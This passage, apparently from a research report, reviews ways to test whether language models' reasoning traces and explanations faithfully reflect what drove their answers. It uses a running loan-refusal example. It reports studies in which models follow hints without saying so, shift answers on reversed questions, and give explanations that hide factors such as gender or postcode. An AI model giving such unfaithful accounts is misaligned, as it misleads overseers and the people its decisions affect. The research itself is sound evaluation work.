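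Models may also acknowledge hints in a test prompt more readily than influences in real use. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models signs of a user's preferences, such as their political leanings. The signs appeared either in the user's message or in a document that a software tool returned, and either stated the preference or only implied it. Every model was less likely to record a decision to tailor its answer when the sign came through a tool or when it was implicit. The gap between message and tool ranged from 0.08 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. A loan model that fetches bank statements gets much of its information through tools, so testing it with a hint typed into the prompt could make its traces look more open than they are.

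Gema and colleagues also report how often an answer follows the cue without saying so, as a share of all the cases with a cue:

unacknowledged influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that acknowledge it)

This corrects a flaw in the usual score, which can be higher for a model whose explanations mislead readers more often. If a model follows 2% of hints and its explanations never mention them, it scores 0%, though it misleads readers in only 2% of cases. If a model follows every hint and its explanations mention half of them, it scores 50% but misleads readers in 50% of cases.

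### What counts as an acknowledgement

The choice of judge in the last step affects the result more than one would hope. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces, all from cases where a hint had changed the answer. The first searched for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second added a panel of three language models for traces that matched no pattern. The third was a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

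| Traces that acknowledge the hint | Word patterns | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |

The choice of classifier can reverse the order of two models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models when the panel judges the traces and seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 does, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. The classifiers disagree most about hints that flatter a person's opinion. For those hints, the panel accepted 883 traces that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted only two that the panel rejected. Young attributes this to a difference in standards, because mentioning a hint is an easier test to meet than presenting it as a reason.

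In one example from the Redwood post, DeepSeek R1 works through a contract law question, arrives at option B, and notes that the data attached to the question also give B. One judge, Claude 3 Opus, counted this as acknowledging the hint. Claude Opus 4.8 did not, because the legal argument would have led to B anyway. Both readings seem defensible.

This makes the 2025 figures hard to interpret. The Redwood researcher could not reproduce the 39% for DeepSeek R1 with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, but came close with Claude 3 Opus, a model from the period of the original study. The figure therefore seems to depend on the judge as well as the model. Broad patterns depend less on the judge than exact rates do. When Gema and colleagues rescored their traces with a second judge, every model's acknowledgement rate went up, but the main findings held. A lender that uses a judge model should publish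 the instructions it gave the judge and have people label a sample of the traces.

### Hints that work without being named

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the hint test itself. They argue that every trace must leave things out, so one that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. They also argue that the hint may have influenced the answer through the steps the trace does contain. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests that many such traces are more than after-the-fact justifications. The sentences in a trace help the model reach an answer, and naming the hint may not help with that.

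Zaman and Srivastava ran a hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the traces failed in every setting. They then tested the failed traces in other ways. Replacing a trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. Altering that model's parameters so that it "unlearned" single reasoning steps changed the answer for at least half of the traces they could test. Many of the traces that failed the hint test therefore still affected the models' answers.

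Their mediation analysis separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the trace. Suppose the loan model refuses an application with a probability of 0.20. The probability is 0.35 if we add the colleague's note to the file but keep the old trace, and 0.60 if we keep the original file but use the trace the model wrote after seeing the note. The note's direct effect is 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15, and its indirect effect is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. For hints that cited a professor's opinion, the indirect effect differed clearly from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, although none of these traces mentioned the hint.

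Another part of their case is weaker. They sampled many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this chance reached almost 90% with 16 traces, which they take as a sign of incompleteness. But a model that mentions the hint at random in only 10% of its traces would already reach 1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 81%. They reply that chance would produce similar growth for every type of hint, whereas two of the three types stayed almost flat. But a type of hint that the models almost never mention would also stay flat. The judge they used to detect mentions of the hint was also poor. Only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the hint did, and it found only 31% of those that did. But the results of the dots and unlearning tests stayed the same when they kept only traces that contained none of the hint's words.

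A failed hint test probably doesn't prove that the trace had no effect on the decision. For a refused applicant, however, the distinction hardly matters. If the postcode made the model write a page about debts, and that page led to the refusal, the applicant still doesn't know about the postcode. The applicant also receives only one letter, so it doesn't help that one of 16 would have included the reason.

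### Reversed questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful traces without planting artificial influences such as hints. They asked 15 models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", each in a separate conversation. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. When asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 runs, correctly reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In the example they print, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

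They tested 4,834 pairs, with 10 answers to each question, and counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on its reverse.
- Its answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 percentage points.
- The question it did worse on was one where the correct answer went against that leaning.

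The conditions are meant to identify a bias towards yes or no that the traces never mention. The rates ranged from 0.04% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. Earlier versions of the study reported 3.2% to 19.6%, and the rates fell when the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining questions are still ambiguous, which is a caveat to the lowest rates.

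A rival explanation is that the question's wording affects which facts the model recalls, and that its stated reasoning faithfully reflects how it used them. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that they have not settled whether the facts lead to the answer or the answer determines the facts. Their best evidence against simple recall is that in a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the model used the same facts both times but changed its argument. In 52%, only the facts changed, so the rival explanation is harder to dismiss there. They reply that a model which gives the right date for one question and a wrong one for its reverse seems to be choosing facts to fit the answer.

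For the lender, this test has a serious flaw because it misses any consistent bias. The lender could ask the model whether applicant A is a better risk than applicant B, and then whether B is a better risk than A. A model biased against B's postcode would prefer A both times and pass. Reversed questions detect a tendency to answer yes or no, or to favour whichever applicant is named first.

The two tests also have little in common. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not mention 75% of the hints it used, yet only 0.04% of its pairs failed the reversed-question test. The hint score counts only cases in which an influence definitely changed the answer, while the reversed-question score counts all pairs, most of which contain no influence for the model to leave out.

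### Comparing effects with mentions

A loan letter usually gives several reasons, so the lender needs a test that covers more than one influence. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares how much each concept in a question affects the model's answer with how often the model's explanations cite that concept. A concept is a meaningful item, such as an applicant's income, rather than a single word.

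Suppose several items affect the decision to refuse an applicant. The researcher changes one item at a time and records how much the probability of approval changes. The table shows these effects and three possible letters, with 1 for each item the letter names as a reason and 0 for the others.

| Item | Effect on approval | Letter A | Letter B | Letter C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
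| Debt | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Job tenure | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Postcode | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Age | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation with the effects** | | **0.40** | **0.95** | **0.82** |

The average effect is 0.164. The effects of the three items named in letter A differ from that average by 0.136, 0.086 and −0.114, and these differences add up to 0.108. Dividing that sum by the spread of the two columns, √0.0609 × √1.2 = 0.2704, gives a correlation of 0.40. Letter B names the postcode instead of job tenure, so its sum is 0.258 and its correlation is 0.95.

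Letter C shows the risk of reporting only the correlation. Like letter A, it omits the postcode, but it scores 0.82 because it doesn't cite job tenure, which is unimportant. The correlation measures how well a letter matches the overall pattern, so the omitted postcode counts as one miss among five.

Matton and colleagues use more refined quantities. They define the causal effect of a concept C in a question x as

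CE(x, C) = average over other values c′ of KL( answers to x with c′ ‖ answers to x )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is 0 if they are identical. It works for any number of possible answers, but unlike the simple differences in the table, it can give different values for changes of the same size. A rise in approval from 50% to 80% gives 0.19, while a rise from 1% to 31% gives 0.82.

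The explanation-implied effect, EE(x, C), is the probability that an explanation presents C as an influence, averaged over the original question and its altered versions. It replaces the 0s and 1s in the table with frequencies. Faithfulness on a question is the correlation between the two sets of values, and faithfulness on a dataset is the average over its questions.

Their estimator also differs from the simple correlation. A correlation over five items is very noisy, and so are effects estimated from a few dozen answers. They therefore fit a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates the effects for all questions together, so that the data from each question informs the estimates for the others. It assumes that concepts of the same category, such as symptoms, have effects of similar size across questions. To measure faithfulness, they put both sets of values on a common scale and regress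 the explanation-implied effects on the causal ones, which makes the slope equal to the correlation. They then pull the slope for each question towards a slope for the whole dataset.

An auxiliary language model lists the concepts in each question, rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed, and checks which concepts the explanations cite. Matton and colleagues used 30 questions from BBQ, a dataset designed to reveal social bias, and 30 from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. They collected 50 responses to each version of each question. The brackets give 90% credible intervals, the ranges that contain the true value with 90% probability under their statistical model.

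| Model | BBQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 [0.42, 1.00] | 0.50 [0.18, 0.77] |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 [0.24, 0.86] | 0.34 [0.05, 0.65] |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 [0.28, 0.91] | 0.30 [0.01, 0.59] |

The oldest model has the highest scores, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking could easily be wrong. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the method is now more interesting than the scores.

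The method is useful mainly because it shows what explanations leave out. One MedQA question describes a 19-year-old who has collapsed at cheerleading practice and refuses to eat. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers (0.32), but the explanations never mentioned it and always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. On BBQ, the method found some explanations that omitted the influence of social bias and others that omitted the apparent influence of safety training. In one case, GPT-4o declined to say which of two men was incompetent, citing the ambiguity of the question, but it often picked one of them once the researchers removed the information about who was rich.

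The method is less reliable when concepts are correlated. If the lender changes an applicant's income but not the bank statements, the two conflict, and the method counts the model's reaction to the conflict as an effect of income. The auxiliary model also sometimes makes mistakes when editing the questions.

### How length affects the score

An explanation that mentions more words is more likely to mention the right one. Siegel and colleagues examine an older test that inserts a word into the input, keeps the cases in which the answer changes, and counts how many explanations mention the word. A model could get a perfect score by repeating its entire input. Measuring the correlation between a word's influence and its mention in the explanation avoids this problem, because the explanation has to mention influential words more often than others. But this measure favours short explanations.

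Suppose the lender makes 1,000 small changes to loan files and only 20 of them alter the decision.

| Letters | Mention a change that mattered | Mention a change that didn't | Share of important changes mentioned | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 8 of 20 | 20 of 980 | 40% | 0.32 |
| Detailed | 16 of 20 | 200 of 980 | 80% | 0.20 |
| Copy of the whole file | 20 of 20 | 980 of 980 | 100% | Undefined |

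The detailed letters mention twice as many of the real influences but have a lower correlation. Important changes are so rare that the 200 irrelevant mentions lower the correlation more than the 8 extra relevant ones raise it. Siegel and colleagues likewise found that one model appeared more faithful when told to be concise. On one dataset, only 1.4% of the inserted words changed its answer.

To fix this, they have the model write explanations of several lengths, plot the share of important changes mentioned against the share of unimportant ones, and measure the area under the curve. The result is 0.5 for explanations that carry no information and 1 for perfect ones. The brief and detailed letters together would get about 0.83. This is a fairer way to compare models, but it doesn't score the particular letter an applicant reads. A lender comparing two kinds of letter would do better to keep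 them the same length.

Siegel and colleagues also found that larger models were more faithful on every measure, across 75 models. This seems at odds with the high scores of GPT-3.5 in the study by Matton and colleagues. The tasks may explain the difference. Siegel and colleagues used common-sense questions, and they point out that an accurate model's true explanation for these is probably also plausible. The true explanation and the plausible one differ when a loan model relies on postcodes.

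### Unstable answers

All of these tests assume that when the answer changes, the researcher's edit caused it. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for language models. The same input can produce different answers on different runs, so a single run proves little. Tiny changes that should be irrelevant, such as a missing comma, can also alter the answer, and so can asking for an explanation. A model may also ignore the edited text and rely on what it learned in training, or react to the edit because it looks unnatural.

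The first problem is that a model's answer can change by chance, though this is manageable. When the Redwood researcher repeated questions that Claude Opus 4.1 had got wrong, without any hint, the model got them right about 31% of the time. If the prompt had included a hint towards the right answer, those changes would have been attributed to the hint, and a reasoning trace that didn't mention it would have looked dishonest. Setting a model to always pick its most probable output doesn't reliably prevent chance changes, since several closed models still varied from run to run.

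More runs help. If the approval rate is near 50%, the difference between two versions of a file has a standard error of 0.22 with 10 runs of each, 0.10 with 50 runs and 0.03 with 500. An effect of 0.05, like that of job tenure in the table, would be too small to detect reliably on a single file with 50 runs of each version. This is why Matton and colleagues had to pool their questions. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a study of how models follow hints, used 500 runs for each question and condition with two of its three models.

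To control for sensitivity to wording, the lender can make edits that shouldn't matter, such as writing a date in another format, and measure how much approval changes. If a new date format shifts it by 0.04, an effect of 0.05 for job tenure means very little, but 0.20 for the postcode is still large by comparison. The model may also react to edits because they look unnatural. This is harder to rule out, but using real postcodes and having someone read the edited files should make it less likely.

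### Choosing tests for a user study

The type of explanation and the type of influence narrow the choice considerably.

| Test | Where it fits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the trace short | Traces written before the answer | Reasons that the trace never states |
| Planted hints | Checking whether a text discloses one known influence | Every other influence |
| Reversed questions | Yes-or-no comparisons | Biases that are the same in both orders |
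| Concept edits | Explanations that cite items in a file | Items nobody thought of changing, or that change together |

Concept edits are the natural choice for the refusal letters. A hint test would suit a different concern, such as whether the model defers to notes from senior staff.

Whichever test they use, researchers should score the text that participants read. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning text but only about 28.6% of their answer text. A score measured on the reasoning text therefore doesn't apply to a study that shows officers the answer text.

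Another difficulty is that users rate individual letters, whereas most of the results above are averages for a model. On the cheerleader question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's faithfulness was −0.27 with an interval from −0.75 to 0.22, which is too imprecise to compare with user ratings. For a user study, testing a few files thoroughly makes more sense than testing many lightly. A file with five items has six versions, the original and one edit for each item. Running each version 500 times takes 3,000 runs per file, or 36,000 for 12 files. The researcher then records which items the letter in the study names, rather than how often the model's letters name them in general. The effects still describe how the model tends to treat that file, and the single run that produced the refusal may have been unusual.

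The lender should report at least two measures, such as the correlation and a list of items that clearly affected the decision but don't appear in the letter. Letter C has a high correlation but omits the postcode, which belongs on the list. A letter that recites the whole file leaves the list empty, but its correlation is undefined. The lender should keep the two measures separate because an average would hide these cases. If applicants' ratings rise with one measure and not the other, the lender learns which kind of unfaithfulness its readers can notice. A simulatability test, in which readers predict the model's answers to new files, can add a third measure that doesn't depend on a judge deciding what counts as a mention.

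## Testing whether readers can predict and trace the model's behaviour

In a simulatability test, a reader uses one explanation to predict the model's other answers. The test combines the human and objective sides of an evaluation because it needs a human reader, as a questionnaire does, but measures how well the reader's predictions match the model's behaviour.

### Precision and generality

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied this kind of test to free-form explanations from language models. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. It answered yes, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but when asked, it answered no. The explanation was factually correct and well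 argued, but it gave readers a wrong idea of how the model behaves.

Their procedure has four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write follow-up questions that the explanation should help to settle, ten for each yes-or-no question.
3. Readers infer the model's answer to each follow-up, or mark it as impossible to infer.
4. The model answers the follow-ups itself, and the researchers compare its answers with the readers' inferences.

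Let C* be the set of follow-ups for which readers could infer an answer, h(x′) the answer they inferred for follow-up x′, and o(x′) the model's actual answer. Then

precision = number of x′ in C* with h(x′) = o(x′), divided by the size of C*

generality = 1 − average of α(x′, x″) over all pairs of different follow-ups in C*

Here α measures how similar two follow-ups are, for example by the share of words they have in common. If three follow-ups have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.7 and the generality is 0.3. "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it settles a wider range of questions. Researchers need both measures, since Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between them (−0.007 to 0.048).

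Readers can disagree about what an explanation implies, so Chen and colleagues told them to infer an answer only if the explanation entails it, using common sense to fill gaps. If the explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, readers should infer that the model would answer yes when asked whether pigs can, because pigs are omnivores. If the explanation is only that omnivores can eat meat, readers should not infer an answer about chopsticks. Even with this rule and a qualifying exam, readers agreed only moderately. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.50 on yes-or-no questions.

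As a check, the researchers forced a model to explain answers it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect bad explanations. Normal explanations averaged about 80% precision on yes-or-no questions. They averaged 89% on a second task, predicting which of two replies to an online post people preferred, where GPT-4 replaced the human readers. GPT-4's explanations were about six points more precise than those of GPT-3.5, though both models are now very old. Reasoning written before the answer had no clear advantage over an explanation written afterwards, as the averages differed by little more than a point on each task, in opposite directions. This is surprising because only reasoning written first can influence the answer.

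### Why a test needs a baseline

Readers who reach a precision of 80% might do nearly as well without any explanation. Suppose the lender in the running example makes five changes to the refused file and asks officers to predict the model's answers with no letter, with the letter that cites debts, or with the letter that cites the postcode.

| Change to the file | No letter | Debt letter | Postcode letter | Model's answer |
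|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another postcode | Refuse | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Debts halved | Refuse | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Debts doubled | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Another employer | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Another postcode and slightly larger debts | Refuse | Refuse | Can't tell | Approve |
| **Correct** | **3 of 5** | **2 of 5** | **4 of 4** | |

An officer without a letter expects the model to refuse again and is right 60% of the time. The debt letter has a precision of 40%, so an officer would predict better without it. A strict reader might object that the letter doesn't say what happens if the debts are halved. Leaving out that file would raise precision to 50%, so the score depends on how strictly readers interpret the letter. The postcode letter has a precision of 100%, but only because precision excludes the file for which the letter gives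 no clear prediction.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had already designed a test that deals with these problems. Participants predicted a model's answers without explanations, then predicted the same answers with them, so any improvement could be credited to the explanations. They had to answer every question. In the test with altered inputs, the model changed its answer half the time, so participants could not do well by always predicting that it would stay the same. The researchers also used equal numbers of right and wrong model answers. This kept participants from doing well by just giving the correct answer themselves.

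In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) call reasoning actively helpful if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one in a single case, and actively harmful if it does the reverse. In the table, the postcode letter is actively helpful for the first file and the debt letter is actively harmful for the second. A lender should count both kinds of letter, because helpful letters can offset harmful ones in an average.

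### Do people prefer the explanations that help them predict?

Chen and colleagues also asked people how plausible the explanations were. Each question had four explanations, written by two models either before or after answering. Within these sets of four, the average correlation between plausibility and precision was +0.012, so plausibility was almost unrelated to whether an explanation helped people predict the model. Different raters' plausibility scores correlated at +0.388, which suggests that people shared some idea of what makes an explanation plausible. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to please human raters may not make their explanations more precise.

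Their argument that noise can't account for so weak a correlation is less certain than it sounds, because readers could infer an answer for only about 59% of the follow-ups, or around six per explanation. A single different answer would change an explanation's precision by 17 percentage points. Agreement between raters doesn't measure this noise, so an analysis has to correct for it separately.

Hase and Bansal reported a similar result three years earlier, for explanations that did not come from language models. They tested five algorithmic methods on 32 students, using film reviews and census records. One method, LIME, approximates a model's behaviour near one input with a simple weighted sum and shows the weights. The students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?"

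Higher ratings did not clearly go with more accurate predictions of the model's behaviour. A rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for census records (95% confidence intervals). Hase and Bansal note that this does not show there is no relationship. At the upper end of these intervals, explanations rated 6 would go with about ten more correct predictions in every hundred than those rated 4, a difference that would matter to a lender.

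User ratings alone can miss large differences in how much explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. One method combined the other four kinds of explanation, and users rated it among the best, but on census records it improved their predictions by only 0.3 percentage points. LIME, which users also rated highly, improved them by 11.25 points, the only clear improvement for either kind of data.

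### Predicting text instead of a yes or no

Many systems produce text, and nobody can predict a whole summary word for word. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore split each explanation into small units of information. Suppose a model explains that its summaries should include the key event and any quotations. A new article is a fair test if it contains both. If the model's summary then mentions the event but leaves out the quotations, it matches one unit of two:

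precision = number of units that appear in the new output ÷ number of units in the explanation

For medical advice, the researchers sorted the units into patient details and suggestions. They used the details to decide whether a new case was a fair test, and the new output had to contain the suggestions.

| Task | Explanation before the output | Explanation after the output |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.81 | 0.89 |
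| Medical advice | 0.51 | 0.59 |

These figures come from human annotators judging explanations by GPT-4 Turbo. A larger automatic evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3 gave 0.66 to 0.93 for summaries and 0.46 to 0.66 for medical advice. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models describe their behaviour better on tasks that depend on skill than on tasks that depend on knowledge. A small change in a patient's story, such as a new caffeine supplement, can change the advice completely.

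The comparison has no baseline, and most readers would expect a news summary to include the key event even without an explanation. The medical explanations were also harder to process. GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of them correctly, compared with 96% for summaries, and once listed a possible cause as a symptom. However, precision rose to 1.00 when the researchers showed the model its original explanation while it wrote the new outputs, so the low medical scores are probably not just an effect of the scoring.

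### How much explanations improve prediction

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, build the baseline into the score itself. Their normalized simulatability gain is

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

where A_with and A_without are the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation. The denominator is the largest improvement still possible. A score of 1 means that the explanations make prediction perfect, 0 means that they don't help, and a negative score means that they mislead. In the loan table, the debt letter scores (0.4 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = −0.5. An officer with the postcode letter who guesses "refuse" when unsure gets four of five right, for a score of (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5.

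Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, all of which have newer successors. The models made yes-or-no judgements about profiles from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. The researchers paired each of 7,000 profiles with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. A lender could do this with past applications. Using real files avoids the contradictions that editing can create, but the lender may not find many pairs of applicants who differ only in their postcode.

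Five other language models predicted the answers. Explanations from every model tested improved the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or an NSG of 11% to 37%. In the best cases, the explanations removed about a third of the errors. The gain ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. Very small models gave the worst explanations of themselves, but among the larger commercial models, size made no consistent difference.

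Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because no one can perfectly predict a model that answers inconsistently. The researchers estimated this limit by running two models repeatedly. A predictor that always knew each model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were 36% and 35%, so inconsistency explains only a small part of the shortfall.

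Mayne, Kang and colleagues motivate NSG by arguing that hint tests no longer work because the newest models ignore the hints. The Redwood post disputes this (see the previous section). NSG is useful either way because it covers ordinary influences that nobody planted. But because it is an average, it can miss a rare influence.

### How much of the gain is self-knowledge?

To test whether any sensible explanation would help a predictor, regardless of its source, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model that belonged to another family and had given the same answer. They used the top three models from each family.

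| Model family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Self-explanations did better than another model's explanations in every family, even when the other model was stronger, and all five confidence intervals exclude zero. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Access to their own reasoning traces can't fully explain the advantage, because the Gemma 3 models don't write such traces and still had it.

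But the advantage makes up only about 5% to 12% of each family's gain. Predictors got the rest from explanations by models that had no access to the original model's computation. The explanations may still be faithful, since different models may well judge heart disease by the same criteria, but a good average score is compatible with explanations that mostly describe how any competent model would approach the task. For the lender, this matters most when the model has an unusual reason for its decision. A separate letter-writing model could easily guess that debts mattered, but it would have little reason to guess that the postcode did.

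*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar result for reasoning traces. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to another question on the same passage. The gains are percentage-point increases in how often the prediction exactly matched the model's answer.

| What the predictor received | Gain |
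|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence of the passage, quoted in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word or phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The fluent version did much worse than the plain template, so its smoother style did not make up for whatever the rewriting lost. The traces did best, but the Llama model's trace improved predictions of the other two models by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself, so about three quarters of its benefit was not specific to Llama. In one successful example, the trace includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the new question is when that office was founded. The predictor could take the answer from the trace without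 learning anything about how the model reasons. This may be why traces had such a large advantage here but none in the study by Chen and colleagues.

### Explanations that mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

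In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this would expect it to continue again if the men and women changed places. Instead, it chose to swerve into the men. Its explanation had not mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved the same way.

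Misleading explanations did not usually involve protected characteristics. When models judged whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex, race or age did not. The researchers think that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task. This is mildly reassuring for a lender, but the finding is about averages, so a particular model's explanations could still hide its use of postcodes.

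Training can make explanations more predictive, though so far mainly for influences developers already know about. Hase and Potts rewarded models for reasoning that let another model predict their answers. This improved a combined score for detecting the influence of hints planted in the prompt by 35 points, but accuracy on general follow-up questions rose by only about 2 points.

### People gain less than predictor models

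All the predictors in these newer studies of gain were language models, so the results don't show that a loan officer or an applicant would benefit as much. An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), did test people. Its 28 volunteers saw yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered and predicted its answers to altered versions, first without its explanations and then with them.

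| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

People became much more confident but hardly more accurate. Their accuracy rose by two percentage points, an NSG of about 5%, which could easily be due to chance with 700 predictions in each phase. Some of the added confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time. The result should still worry a lender, because its officers might overrule the model less often if they wrongly feel they understand it.

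The participants' comments show how an explanation can make a reader's predictions worse. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant inferred that GPT-4 would consider police work dangerous, and gave up a correct prediction. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that the new question also involved.

Language models doing the same kind of task gained far more than people did, with an average improvement of about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. On the questions that people had also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

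This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 agreed with human readers about as well as the readers agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.49 compared with 0.50). The instructions probably explain the difference. Chen's readers had passed an exam and followed a strict rule about what an explanation entails, while the volunteers guessed however they liked. A language model may be able to stand in for a trained annotator, but not for an applicant reading a letter for the first time. A lender could use models to screen many drafts cheaply, but it should test the final ones on people.

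### Tracing which steps mattered

Officers who see the model's full reasoning trace may want to find and check the sentence that led to the refusal, as well as predict the next decision. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which steps of a trace influenced later ones in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*.

They treated each sentence of a trace as a step and found the influential ones by removal. To test whether an earlier step s_c affected a target step s_t, they deleted s_c, kept all the other steps before the target, and had the model write the next sentence again. In symbols, s_c influences s_t if

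M(q, s₁, …, s_t₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁, …, s_t₋₁ without s_c)

where M is the model's next sentence, q is the question, and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were. The researchers used only clear cases, with ratings of 2 or lower for a change and 8 or higher for no change. They always had the model choose its most probable output, so that random variation would not look like an effect.

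The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solving simple school mathematics problems. In each of 50 questions, 80 people with university degrees saw a trace up to the target step, with four earlier steps marked. They had to pick the one whose removal would change the target. As a hint, they saw how the changed target would begin. Participants got 29% of answers right, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Nobody scored above 48%. Technical education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same step, that step was correct only 40% of the time.

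Levy and colleagues conclude that people construct a story from the trace that doesn't match the model's process. A serious objection is that deleting a sentence may reveal the effects of wording more than of reasoning. Two of the paper's examples support this objection. In a problem about running, the target step is "Each sprint is 60 meters" and the correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." In a problem about buying glasses, the correct choice is "Okay, let's see." Most people chose the step that worked out the discounted price, which is reasonable if they were asked what the solution depends on.

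Always choosing the most probable output makes this worse. If two possible next sentences have probabilities of 51% and 49%, deleting a filler phrase can reverse their ranking, and the test records a complete change. The new sentence may be something the model would otherwise have written a little later. The researchers checked whether the next sentence changed, but not whether the final answer did.

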